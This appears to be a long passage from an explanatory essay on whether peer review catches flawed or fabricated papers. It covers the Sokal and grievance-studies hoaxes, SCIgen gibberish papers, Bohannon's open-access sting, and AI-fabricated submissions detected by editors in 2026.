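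*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two later trials of a simpler approach at seven journals, including the *BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, briefly explained each one, and asked reviewers to check that the manuscript covered them.

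In the first trial, of reports of trial results, the published articles adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. In the second, of plans for future trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is discouraging because the email told reviewers exactly where to look. But the researchers checked the published articles, not the reviews. A reviewer might have asked for a missing detail, but the editor didn't insist on it or the authors ignored the request.

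Longer training may do better. Rohmann and colleagues followed 80 doctoral students through an 18-week course with 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, in which they reviewed real BMJ submissions with an experienced mentor. Two BMJ editors scored each student's reviews without knowing whether they were written before or after the course. The average score rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5, just short of the 0.4-point threshold from the BMJ's earlier trial, although the median rose by 0.5. The study had no control group, so some of the students might have improved anyway. Even after the course, only 6% of them got the top score, compared with 30% of the BMJ's regular reviewers.

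The students' confidence in their ability to review rose much more, from 2.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. In an earlier trial, *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, young doctors who had worked with a mentor also felt they understood research methods better, but their reviews were no better than those of doctors without a mentor.

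## What did the Sokal and grievance-studies hoaxes get accepted?

The editors who ran the experiments at medical journals knew which errors their reviewers were supposed to find. In the two best-known academic hoaxes, both aimed at the humanities and social sciences, the editors were deceived too. *Social Text* printed Alan Sokal's parody in 1996 without showing it to an outside referee. In 2017 and 2018, three writers sent 20 papers to a range of journals, whose referees wrote dozens of reports on them. The second hoax is therefore much better evidence about referees, although people still disagree about how bad its papers were.

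### A physicist writes cultural theory

Sokal, a physicist at New York University, worried that standards of argument were slipping in parts of the American humanities. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, he says he wanted to see whether a leading journal would print an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and suited the editors' politics.

*Transgressing the Boundaries* (Sokal, 1996) begins by dismissing belief in an external world as a "dogma" and declares that physical reality "is at bottom a social and linguistic construct". It then discusses quantum mechanics, general relativity and quantum gravity, a still unfinished theory that would combine the two, while quoting French philosophers and American critics with apparent admiration. It concludes that science should serve progressive politics and will need a new kind of mathematics to do so. The article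 has 109 notes, and the works it cites are all real and accurately quoted.

A reader needs only school mathematics to spot some of the absurdities. Sokal wrote that Einstein's theory had revealed the "ineluctable historicity" of pi and of G, the number that fixes the strength of gravity, as if both were products of their time. Pi is defined as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter in flat geometry, so no discovery in physics can change it. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Weinberg (1996) adds in *Sokal's Hoax* that both numbers still appear as constants in the equations of general relativity.

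Elsewhere Sokal wrote that, just as liberal feminists want legal equality and are pro-choice, mathematicians are content with an "axiom of equality" and an "axiom of choice". The axiom of equality states only that two sets are identical if they have the same members. The axiom of choice states that, given a collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member from each. This has nothing to do with abortion, as the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explain in *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), Lingua Franca's collection of responses to the hoax.

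Other errors take a little more training to see. Sokal called the gravitational field in quantum gravity "non-commuting (and hence nonlinear)". Two operations don't commute if their order matters. If you give a book a quarter turn towards you and then a quarter turn to the left, it ends up in a different position than if you make the turns in the opposite order. But rotations are linear in the mathematical sense, so non-commuting operations aren't necessarily nonlinear. Sokal also presented the "morphogenetic field", a New Age idea, as a leading theory of quantum gravity, a connection he had made up. Weinberg thinks any undergraduate physics student would have caught most of these errors.

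The article's main weakness is its reasoning, so correcting the physics would not have saved it. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a full account of one object may need several points of view that don't fit into a single description. He was writing about things like light, which behaves as a wave in some experiments and as particles in others. Sokal jumps from this to the claim that science has refuted its own "authoritarianism and elitism", and even a reader who knows no physics can see that a step is missing.

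Most of Sokal's article has a meaning, unlike computer-generated papers. In an afterword explaining the parody, Sokal (1996) admits that he tried hard to write meaningless sentences and managed only a handful. Weinberg had expected academic babble and was surprised to find that Sokal's own prose was mostly clear and that the babble was in the quotations.

### What the editors noticed

In a message to an academic mailing list, forwarded by Windward (1996), *Social Text* co-editor Andrew Ross said that the article arrived unsolicited and that the editors thought it "a little hokey". He said they would have rejected it as outdated if a humanist had written it, but they rarely heard from physicists and took this one for an earnest scientist venturing awkwardly into philosophy.

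The editors asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the notes. He resisted, insisting on keeping nearly all the notes because scientists expected thorough documentation. The editors set the article aside. Some months later they were putting together a special issue on the "science wars", a dispute about how far society shapes scientific knowledge, and decided Sokal's piece would fit.

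*Social Text* did not use referees. An editorial collective chose the articles, and Ross compared the journal to the small independent reviews of the political left. Nobody asked a physicist about Sokal's essay. Three decades later, the other co-editor, Bruce Robbins, recalls in *Belittled Magazine* that the essay got only four readings, all positive.

According to Ross, the editors found the article awkward and aimless, and wanted to cut the philosophical speculation, where Sokal had put much of his nonsense. He says they printed it anyway because they were interested in what a physicist might think. But Ross wrote this after Sokal had embarrassed the journal, so it may give the editors too much credit. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal says that parts of their chronology conflict with letters and emails he kept, and that their explanations "if true may be more damning than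 the incident itself".

Steve Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, reacted much as Ross says the editors did. Fuller admitted in Lingua Franca that he hadn't spotted the hoax at first. He had noticed that something was wrong with the article, but assumed that Sokal was a physicist who didn't know the history of his own subject and had fallen back on fashionable jargon.

### The editors' replies

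Sokal revealed the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca* a couple of weeks after the issue came out, according to Physics Today's *Commentators reexamine physicist Alan Sokal's purposeful 1996 parody paper* (2017). The first reactions were defiant. One editor suspected the article had been sincere and that Sokal had since lost his nerve. Stanley Aronowitz, a co-founder of the journal, called Sokal "ill-read and half-educated", according to Democracy's *The Science Wars Redux*.

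Ross soon wrote in Times Higher Education that publishing the article had been a mistake, but that any publication can fall for a well-made hoax and that journals like *Social Text* depend on their authors' good faith. Robbins conceded in *On Being Hoaxed* that the editors should have shown the article to a physicist and should not have let it pass as "philosophically and stylistically awkward but politically convenient".

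Robbins still maintained that the essay had an argument, and pointed out that physicists debate whether an electron has a definite position before anyone measures it. But Sokal drew conclusions about political authority from that debate without giving any reasoning to connect the two.

The collective refused to print Sokal's afterword. Robbins was the only member in favour, and lost after two three-hour meetings.

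The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected more generally that scholars have to trust each other and Sokal had exploited that trust. Boghossian and Nagel answered that the need for trust depends on what the author asks readers to believe. A referee has to take an experimenter's word for what happened in the laboratory, but Sokal reported no experiment, and the flaws in his argument were all on the page.

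That answer works for Sokal, but it doesn't work for some of the papers in the next big hoax, because their authors invented observations.

### Twenty papers in ten months

Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian (not the philosopher who defended Sokal) believed that gender studies, critical race theory and related fields, which they called "grievance studies", had put politics ahead of truth. In 2017 Lindsay and Boghossian published a parody blaming climate change on the concept of the penis, but it appeared in a weak journal that charged authors a fee, and they later accepted much of the criticism of the hoax.

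For the new project, the grievance-studies hoaxers targeted ranked journals, refused to pay for publication, and agreed to confess if an editor or referee asked whether a paper was a hoax. *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018) describes the project and is the main source for how the journals responded.

By the time the grievance-studies hoaxers stopped, journals had accepted seven of their 20 papers and published four of those. The hoaxers had given up on six. They count the other seven as still active, but only three of these were with a journal. Two of the other four had been rejected and not yet sent elsewhere. Their estimate that at least ten papers would eventually have been accepted is therefore partly a guess.

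The early papers were cruder, and they failed. By November 2017 the authors had concluded that they were wrong to think highly regarded journals would print an obvious hoax. One early paper was an autoethnography defending autoethnography, a method in which researchers study their own lives. The last journal to receive it rejected it without sending it to referees.

The authors then read more of the fields' literature, followed the advice in the reviews they received, and wrote papers that more closely resembled genuine ones. The share of their papers that reached full peer review rose from zero at first to 94% after a few months.

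The grievance-studies papers received more than 40 reports from referees and editors, totaling about 30,000 words, or around 700 words each. Most of the papers clearly had readers, but there were exceptions. The *Journal of Poetry Therapy* accepted a rambling monologue without any comments, although much of it came from a program that generates teenage poetry. Another journal said two experts had reviewed a paper on feminism and artificial intelligence, but the only comment it passed on was a request to shorten the paper and follow the house style.

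### Dogs, waitresses and Hitler

The most famous of the papers appeared in *Gender, Place and Culture*, a leading journal of feminist geography. Its listed author, Helen Wilson, and her observations were invented. The paper claimed that she had spent a year watching dogs and their owners in the dog parks of Portland, Oregon. She had supposedly inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs while asking the owners about their own sexuality, and had seen about one "dog rape" an hour. The paper also reported that owners were more tolerant when a male dog mounted a female than when he mounted another male. It presented this as evidence of how people think about sexual violence and how men might unlearn it.

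One referee called the paper "incredibly innovative, rich in analysis, and extremely well-written", and especially praised its fieldwork. The other expected it to make "an important contribution to feminist animal geography" after minor revisions. According to the authors, the hourly rate of dog rapes was the only detail that made any referee suspicious. The editor chose the paper as one of 12 lead articles for the journal's 25th anniversary.

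A second paper described men's behaviour at Hooters, a restaurant chain where waitresses in revealing outfits serve mostly male customers. The hoaxers submitted it under the name of Richard Baldwin, a real person who had agreed to this. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda point out in a critical reply to the hoax that the hoaxers claimed Baldwin had made 99 visits, recorded 10,000 minutes of conversation and filled more than 600 pages with notes. The paper suggested that men go to such restaurants to act out a kind of dominance that other places no longer tolerate.

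*Men and Masculinities* sent the Hooters paper to referees and rejected it, though the editor predicted it would "doubtless find a receptive audience in another publication". *Sex Roles* accepted it. One referee had questioned the rigour of the data, and another complained the paper was hard to follow.

The third paper, *Our Struggle is My Struggle*, argued that feminists should unite around the most marginalised women instead of emphasising individual choice. The authors say they made it by rewriting part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. A referee at *Feminist Theory* was "extremely sympathetic" to the argument but could not recommend the paper in its current form. The authors then submitted it to *Affilia*, a feminist journal of social work, which accepted it after two rounds of review.

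### What the referees asked for

Referees did find serious faults in some of the papers. In one, four men supposedly watched 2,328 hours of pornography and took a psychological test before and after each session. The authors planned to let their own interpretation override ambiguous statistics, to see whether the journal *Porn Studies* would object. A referee told them to take the numbers out, because "it makes no sense to undertake quantitative analysis for four people". This sound criticism removed most of the deliberate flaw from the next draft, though the authors say they made the change because the editor didn't seem to understand the statistics.

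The same referee wanted the paper published in some form and thought its authors deserved support. The journal asked for a revised version and hadn't decided when the project ended.

Other requests concerned language and politics. A referee at *Fat Studies* objected to the phrase "final frontier" because it suggested colonial conquest, and approvingly quoted the line "a fat body is a legitimately built body". The referee read closely, but mostly not to check whether the argument was sound. A referee for a paper on men and sex toys suggested a new concept, "transhysteria", which the authors gladly adopted.

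The hoaxers also learned from rejections. One of their papers argued that hoaxes are wrong when the target supports social justice and a duty when it doesn't, and the *Journal of Gender Studies* rejected it without review. The hoaxers then wrote another paper without the obvious double standard, arguing that such hoaxes come from ignorance and a wish to protect privilege. The feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* accepted it, and a referee called it "excellent and very timely".

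The hoaxers' essay in Areo quotes mainly the referees' praise, as would be expected from people trying to embarrass a field. But they also put all the reviews online, so anyone can check whether the quotes are representative.

### Did the papers say what their authors claimed?

Newspapers mostly relied on the hoaxers' own descriptions of the papers. Geoff Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, read the papers themselves and found that the most shocking ideas in those descriptions were often milder in the papers or missing.

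The hoaxers said the dog-park paper recommended training men like dogs, and Pluckrose told a television interviewer that this would involve something like electric collars. Cole found that the paper calls the dog training "purely metaphorical". The paper also says men could be "metaphorically 'shocked'" out of accepting sexual violence, which in context means society should teach them better.

The hoaxers described another paper, about teaching, as a proposal to forbid white male students to speak and make them sit on the floor in chains. In the text, the teacher invites white students to sit on the floor or wear "(light) chains", and they can refuse. The method ranks students by privilege to decide who gets priority, but Cole found nothing that prohibits anyone from speaking.

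A third example is the paper on fat bodybuilding, which the hoaxers wrote celebrated morbid obesity as a healthy choice. Cole counted 185 uses of the word "fat" in the paper and none of "morbid obesity".

The largest gap between the hoaxers' description and the text is in the papers based on *Mein Kampf*. Lindsay said in an interview that the hoaxers had taken a chapter of the book and replaced "our movement" with "intersectional feminism". Cole ran the accepted paper through two plagiarism checkers; one found a similarity of 0.2% and the other found none. "Intersectional feminism" appears only four times in the paper, and never in a sentence taken from Hitler. The two texts share five broad ideas, such as a warning against half-measures, but many political manifestos contain most of them.

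A plagiarism checker could miss a paraphrase, so Cole hasn't shown that the authors wrote the paper without working from Hitler's chapter. But they had claimed to have swapped individual words, and Cole's searches are a fair test of that. The referees at *Affilia* can hardly be blamed for not recognising a source that had almost disappeared from the text. One of the other *Mein Kampf* papers does contain a passage about seeing white people everywhere that follows Hitler closely, but *Sociology of Race and Ethnicity* rejected that paper after peer review.

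Cole's case is weaker elsewhere. Inviting students to wear chains because they are white is a startling idea even if the chains are light and the students can refuse. According to the hoaxers, *Hypatia* asked for changes to the paper that proposed this but never objected to the proposal, though it never accepted the paper. They say the paper also recommended that teachers talk over privileged students and mock their comments. Cole does not discuss that claim or mention the 10,000 dogs.

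Cole also disputes the claim that the hoaxers' speed is evidence of low standards. They had pointed out that seven papers in seven years is often enough for a permanent university post, and they had seven accepted within a year. Cole replies that the three of them spent about 155 hours a week on the project, while an average academic spends less than two hours a week writing papers. By that measure they did the work of 84 people. This number is hard to take literally, but the hoaxers saved a lot of time by inventing their data. The dog-park and Hooters papers alone would have needed three years of fieldwork.

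People also disagree about what counts as absurd. The hoaxers thought it ridiculous to treat men's attraction to women as a problem. Alison Phipps, a professor of gender studies, answered in Times Higher Education that questioning heterosexual attraction is a basic premise of the field. Cole adds that the Hooters paper reports customers making crude and degrading remarks, which many readers would object to without any theory.

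When Weinberg first heard about Sokal's hoax, he compared it to an economist who works for a trade union sending a conservative magazine what he thinks are bad arguments against raising the minimum wage. If the magazine prints them, the arguments might still be good. Similarly, a feminist philosopher could sincerely defend *Hypatia*'s paper on hoaxes.

### Bad arguments, false facts and invented data

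A referee can catch a hoax by seeing that the argument doesn't work, that a factual claim is wrong, or that the data aren't real. Referees' chances of doing so varied widely from paper to paper.

| Paper | What it relied on | What a careful reader could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Sokal's article | Bad arguments and false facts | Follow the reasoning, and ask a physicist about the rest |
| Dog parks | Invented data and a strained comparison between dogs and people | Question the numbers and the comparison |
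| Hooters | Invented data | Ask for the notes and recordings |
| *Our Struggle is My Struggle* | An argument its authors thought was bad | Reject the argument, if it is bad |

The dog-park data should have raised doubts. A referee could have calculated from the paper's own figures that inspecting ten thousand dogs in a year meant about 27 a day with no days off, and each inspection supposedly included asking a stranger about sexuality.

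The Hooters numbers are much more believable, because ten thousand minutes over 99 visits is about an hour and 40 minutes per visit, roughly the length of a long meal. Spruce and her co-authors ask why an editor would have considered so much material worthless if it were real. They also stress that peer review depends on honesty, a better defence here than it was for *Social Text*.

The hoaxers supplied most of the details about how each paper fared, so the journals' account is incomplete. Editors at one journal told Phipps they had rejected a paper without sending it to referees, but the hoaxers reported that the journal had asked for a revised version. Phipps also suspects that the four invitations the hoaxers received to review other papers may have been automatic. She partly blames referees' workload, and complains that the hoaxers tested no other fields for comparison.

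The project ended early after a Twitter account that mocks weak scholarship drew attention to the dog-park paper in July 2018. Journalists looked for Helen Wilson and her institute and found no credible trace of either. *Gender, Place and Culture* asked her to prove her identity and published a warning about the paper. The hoaxers confessed to the *Wall Street Journal* in early August and revealed the whole project in October.

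## Did anyone read the computer-generated papers that were accepted?

Referees read most of the grievance-studies papers closely enough to write pages of comments. But engineering publishers have printed papers with no meaning, which suggests that nobody qualified read them. The limited records of how these papers were accepted mostly support that. A 2013 sting provides better numbers. It used a coherent paper with bad experiments, and the journals' replies showed which of them had reviewed it.

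### How SCIgen writes a paper

Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program SCIgen in a week or two. They were tired of emails from conferences asking for papers, and suspected that some of them would accept any paper. MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* traces SCIgen to an earlier program that generated high-school essays, part of a study-guide website that Krohn had co-founded.

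SCIgen uses a context-free grammar. As Labbé, Labbé and Portet explain in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, such a grammar consists of ordinary words, placeholders, and rules for replacing each placeholder with words, more placeholders or both. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its placeholder whatever the surrounding words are. The program replaces each placeholder with a randomly chosen option until no placeholders are left.

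Three rules are enough for a small example. The placeholders are in capitals, and a slash separates the options.

1. SENTENCE → We confirm that THING can be made QUALITY.
2. THING → web browsers / spreadsheets / hash tables
3. QUALITY → compact / empathic / stochastic and QUALITY

The program starts with SENTENCE, which rule 1 turns into "We confirm that THING can be made QUALITY." Suppose it picks the first option in rule 2, which replaces THING with "web browsers". If it then picks the third option in rule 3, QUALITY becomes "stochastic and QUALITY", so it has to use rule 3 again. If it picks "compact" this time, the finished sentence is "We confirm that web browsers can be made stochastic and compact."

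If all the options are equally likely, the chance of getting this sentence is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 27. The rules guarantee correct grammar, but the choice of "web browsers" doesn't depend on the choice of "stochastic", which means random, so any sense in the result is accidental.

SCIgen has many more rules, all written by hand. One template for an opening sentence has a placeholder for a type of scientist and another for a technical noun. It produced "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control", which begins SCIgen's most famous paper. The program builds the rest of the paper the same way, including the graphs and references, and puts the sections in the order a computer scientist would expect.

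Because people wrote the templates, the text looks natural at a glance. Labbé and his co-authors found measurable differences from real papers, but few readers would notice them. SCIgen text contains about 1,540 different words per 10,000, compared with about 2,180 in real computer-science papers. Its sentences are also shorter, averaging 13.7 words instead of 17.3.

According to *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010), SCIgen's papers are practically indistinguishable from human-written ones until somebody who knows the subject tries to understand them.

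### A paper that nobody reviewed

In 2005 the students sent two generated papers to the World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI). The conference rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy". MIT News reported in *Prank research paper makes the grade* that "Rooter" was accepted as a "non-reviewed paper".

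The organisers said that a computer program chose three reviewers at random from each paper's field. A few papers received no reviews by the deadline, and the organisers thought it unfair to reject a paper that no reviewer had rejected. Their published policy allowed this, and they had accepted 10% to 15% of the papers at their recent conferences without review. They also said that one reviewer had warned them that a submission looked like a joke, but they did not say which one. If it was one of SCIgen's, the only reviewer known to have read the program's work that year suspected it was a joke.

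The conference accepted "Rooter" without waiting for any peer review, although people often describe the paper as a failure of peer review. The organisers withdrew the invitation after the story came out. The students had raised about $2,400 from 165 donors, according to MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page, and used it to give randomly generated talks in a room at the conference hotel. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body and large publisher, stopped sponsoring the conference.

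### More than 120 papers at Springer and IEEE

SCIgen is free to download, and other people used it without admitting it. Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, spent two years looking for their papers in published conference proceedings. His method compares how often each word appears in two texts. The distance between the texts is 0 if they use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. SCIgen draws on a limited stock of phrases, so its papers are unusually close to one another, and software can separate them from other papers.

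Labbé found 16 generated papers at Springer and more than 100 at IEEE, in the proceedings of more than 30 conferences held between 2008 and 2013. The publishers withdrew them (*Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, Scientific American). In one, from a 2013 conference in Chengdu, the aim stated in the abstract is to disprove that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". The conference had promised on its website to review each manuscript's merits and contents.

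Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed, but IEEE would not say whether its own were supposed to be. Springer's statement is hard to assess without the reviews, and Labbé's correspondence suggests that some of the conferences were badly run. One man listed as a programme chair told Labbé that he had not done the job. Another man, listed as an author on the spreadsheet paper, told *Nature* that he first heard of it when the organisers contacted his university. According to Arturo Donate in *Vice*, Stribling was not surprised by the discovery and noted that some conferences accept papers without review.

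If reviewers saw these papers, they may not have known the subject. Labbé and colleagues note that SCIgen is especially misleading for naive readers troubled by scientific jargon, and a reviewer from another field might mistake nonsense for advanced work. A reviewer might also have objected and been ignored. It is much harder to believe that a competent computer scientist read the spreadsheet paper carefully and thought it sound.

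Generated papers continued to be published after the withdrawals. Retraction Watch later reported that IOP Publishing was retracting five that had appeared between 2018 and 2020 in a conference series on earth and environmental science. One was titled "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element", and even an editor who knew no mathematics could have questioned whether it belonged in the series. IOP Publishing learned of the papers from an outside whistleblower and said it was investigating why the conference's peer review had not caught them.

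### One paper in 13,000

Labbé could not download every paper in the subscription databases, so he could not tell how many he had missed. Cabanac and Labbé searched much more widely in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021). They used Dimensions, a search engine that indexes the full text of academic papers, to look for phrases from SCIgen's grammar that real authors rarely use. One example is "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done" (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*).

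The detector's precision was 83.6%, so about one in six of the papers it flagged did not come from SCIgen, and a person has to check the results. Precision doesn't measure how many SCIgen papers the search missed, and an author could avoid detection by rewording the stock phrases.

The two researchers found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, and estimated that such papers made up 75 of every million in information and computing sciences. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gives a figure of 4.29 per million for all fields. Generated papers are very rare in print, but nobody knows how many more the reviewers rejected.

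Publishers had dealt with only 46 of the 243 papers (19%), formally retracting 12 and removing 34 without publishing a notice. The other 197 were still available, some for sale. Many had been out for years without any reader getting them withdrawn, so they may have had as few readers after publication as before it. Cabanac (2022), in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, reports that three large publishers, IEEE, Springer and ACM, retracted the papers within months of hearing about them.

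One reason to publish gibberish is to collect citations, which employers and funders use to judge researchers. SCIgen normally invents its references, but Cabanac and Labbé found papers in which somebody had replaced them with genuine ones, so that each real paper listed gained a citation. Labbé had shown in 2010 how well this can work by adding 102 SCIgen papers by an imaginary scientist, Ike Antkare, to Google Scholar. Antkare soon had an h-index of 94, meaning that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each, and became the 21st most cited scientist in the world. Google Scholar collects papers automatically, without sending them to referees. Subscription services are supposed to be more selective, but *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* found generated papers in IEEE's database too.

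Someone who submits a paper only to have its references counted doesn't need readers, and has good reason to pick a conference that won't check it. The papers Cabanac and Labbé found therefore probably came from unusually careless conferences and journals.

Software can keep these papers out even when no one reads them carefully. The repository arXiv posts papers without peer review but screens submissions with software, and Cabanac reports that arXiv had wrongly let in only one SCIgen paper. Springer released a free detection program in 2015.

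### Counterfeit consciousness

Established journals have also published text that a specialist would very likely have noticed was wrong. In 2021 Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov described papers full of "tortured phrases", odd synonyms for standard terms. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a common machine-learning method, becomes "irregular timberland". They suspected that authors had run other people's text through rewriting software, which can hide plagiarism.

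Many of these papers were in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal founded in 1976. The researchers collected the submission and acceptance dates of 1,078 of its articles. The median time from submission to acceptance was 161 days in the volumes from 2018 to 2020 and 25 days in those from early 2021, although the journal was publishing far more articles by then. One block of 30 articles had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, to within a day.

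The dates and the phrases together suggest that the journal approved papers in batches, with little or no expert reading. A quick decision alone doesn't prove that nobody read a paper, since a prompt referee can finish in a week, but 30 sets of authors and referees would not normally keep the same timetable. Elsevier acknowledged errors and asked experts to reassess about 400 articles.

### A cancer drug from lichen

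Outsiders have to reconstruct all these cases. John Bohannon's sting, which *Science* published in October 2013, is more informative because he kept his correspondence with every journal. His paper also made sense. It described a lichen molecule that slowed the growth of cancer cells. A program made hundreds of versions with the same scientific content by changing the molecule, the lichen and the type of cancer.

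Bohannon wanted a paper that any competent reviewer would reject, and gave it at least three serious flaws:

- The caption of the first graph claimed that the effect depended on the dose, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every concentration, over a range of five orders of magnitude.
- The molecule was dissolved in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol, which is toxic to cells. The untreated cells used for comparison got no alcohol, so the alcohol could explain the whole effect.
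- A second experiment claimed that the molecule made cells more sensitive to radiation, but the comparison cells received no radiation at all.

A reader could find all of these in the paper without seeing the raw data. The first requires only a look at the graph.

Between January and August 2013, Bohannon sent the paper to 304 open-access journals, one per publisher. Open-access journals are free to read, and in this field they usually charge the author instead. Bohannon invented the authors and their African institutions. Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review* quotes his explanation that an editor who found no trace of them online might be less suspicious if the authors were in a developing country.

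By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 seemed to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering it. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted.

Some acceptances came from journals with well-known publishers. Sage's *Journal of International Medical Research* asked for no changes to the science and sent a bill for $3,100. Its editor took full responsibility but said the paper could still have failed at the technical editing stage, which the fee covered. The man listed as editor-in-chief of *Drug Invention Today*, which Elsevier published for another owner, said he had had no access to the editorial process since April. When Bohannon told another editor the paper was fatally flawed and should be retracted, the editor answered that a correction would be enough, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs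 hundreds of open access journals with fake papers*.

*PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal, did much better. It was the only journal to raise possible ethical problems, such as the missing information about the animals that had supplied the cells. It then sent the paper to reviewers and rejected it two weeks later for its poor scientific quality.

### Were the journals a fair sample?

Bohannon took 167 of the journals from the Directory of Open Access Journals, 121 from Jeffrey Beall's list of possible predatory publishers, and 16 that were on both. So 45% of the sample was already under suspicion, and a different mix of the two lists could have given a very different overall acceptance rate.

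Critics objected more strongly that Bohannon had not tested any subscription journals. He agreed that this was a limitation, and told Retraction Watch that he had considered including them, but that they often take months to decide, and sometimes more than a year. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting"*, argued that a fair comparison would need subscription journals of similar age and standing, but expected open-access journals to still accept more. Labbé pointed out that the SCIgen papers he had found all appeared in subscription products, and saw little evidence that open-access publishers necessarily review less strictly.

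Without that comparison, the sting can't establish whether charging authors lowers standards. The comparison matters less for judging whether anyone read the paper, because Bohannon could see what each journal sent back.

### Unread, or read and misjudged?

Of the 255 journals that made a decision, only 106 showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and about 70% of those accepted it. Most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Just 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. The table uses these figures to divide up the 157 acceptances, and its first two rows are approximate because the 70% is rounded.

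| What happened before the journal accepted the paper | Journals | Share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of any review | about 83 | 53% |
| A review that mentioned none of the scientific problems | about 58 | 37% |
| A review that mentioned scientific problems, which the editor overrode | 16 | 10% |

In about half of the acceptances, there is no evidence that anyone assessed the paper. In another tenth, a reviewer found the flaws but the editor accepted the paper anyway. At most 37% of the acceptances could be cases where an expert read the paper and missed its flaws.

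Journals that showed no sign of review accepted the paper less often (about 56%) than those that did. This doesn't mean that reviewers made decisions worse, because a good editor rejects a hopeless paper without sending it to a reviewer, as the BMJ's editors did with most submissions. Bohannon would have counted such a rejection as a decision without review.

The true share of experts who missed the flaws is probably well below 37%, since a reviewer who comments only on the formatting may not be an expert or may not have read the science. The BMJ's first experiment, in which reviewers caught about a quarter of the planted errors, allows a rough estimate. If reviewers had the same chance of spotting each of Bohannon's three flaws, 58% would mention at least one. Only 34% of the journals that reviewed his paper did, even though he had meant the flaws to be obvious.

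At a success rate of 58%, about 62 capable reviewers would have produced the 36 critical reviews, and the other 26 would have missed all three flaws. Even if all 26 of their journals accepted the paper, they would account for only about one acceptance in six. The estimate assumes one reviewer per journal and treats the three flaws as independent, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

No such calculation is possible for the SCIgen papers, because hardly any of their reviews are public. But a capable reader with a one-in-four chance of noticing a missing control group should be far more likely to notice that a paper about empathic spreadsheets is nonsense. Probably almost none of the accepted SCIgen papers fooled an expert who had read them.

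## Can editors and reviewers recognise papers made up by modern AI?

Unlike SCIgen, AI language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude choose each word based on the text before it. They can clearly describe an experiment that never took place, using the right technical terms and plausible numbers. Someone has to check such a paper's claims to tell whether it is genuine.

Editors who did this in 2026 caught some fakes. But reviewers have let thousands of references to nonexistent articles into print, although anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two.

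### Why style is no longer enough

Chatbot-like prose is a poor sign that a paper is made up, because honest researchers use chatbots too. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

Software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote has the same problem, and its scores can depend heavily on the settings. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran one such program, Pangram, on 971 position papers submitted in 2026. Pangram rated 273 of them as 100% AI, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. With a different setting, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Even a perfect detector would only identify who wrote the text, and a person can write the text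 that reports an invented result.

Plagiarism checks have also become weaker because AI can reword an entire published paper. According to a *Nature* report reposted on Slashdot, researchers found more than 400 copycat papers in 112 journals and showed that AI-generated studies could get past publishers' plagiarism software.

AI models tend to reuse the same names when asked to make up experts. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" have appeared as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors in hundreds of AI-generated documents, according to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*. Searching for such names would catch careless fakes, much as searching for stock phrases caught papers generated by SCIgen, but an author can change a name in seconds.

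### An election that never took place

The economic historian Mark Koyama was handling a submission to *Explorations in Economic History* about the Ottoman constitutional elections of 1918, which never took place. The paper asked whether the growth of the textile industry had increased support for the radical left. Koyama (2026), in *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, describes it as plausible on the surface, with a valid question and a strategy for separating cause from coincidence. He was about to send it to experts on the Ottoman Empire when he wondered whether the empire had held elections that year.

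Koyama then gave the paper to Claude, which noticed that every statistical model adjusted for the distance to Petrograd and Moscow. The author had taken the whole analysis from a 2025 article about the Russian election of 1917 and moved it to another country. The political parties were made up, and some of the places that supposedly voted had belonged to Greece for years. A map gave a latitude of 62.5 degrees, far north of Turkey.

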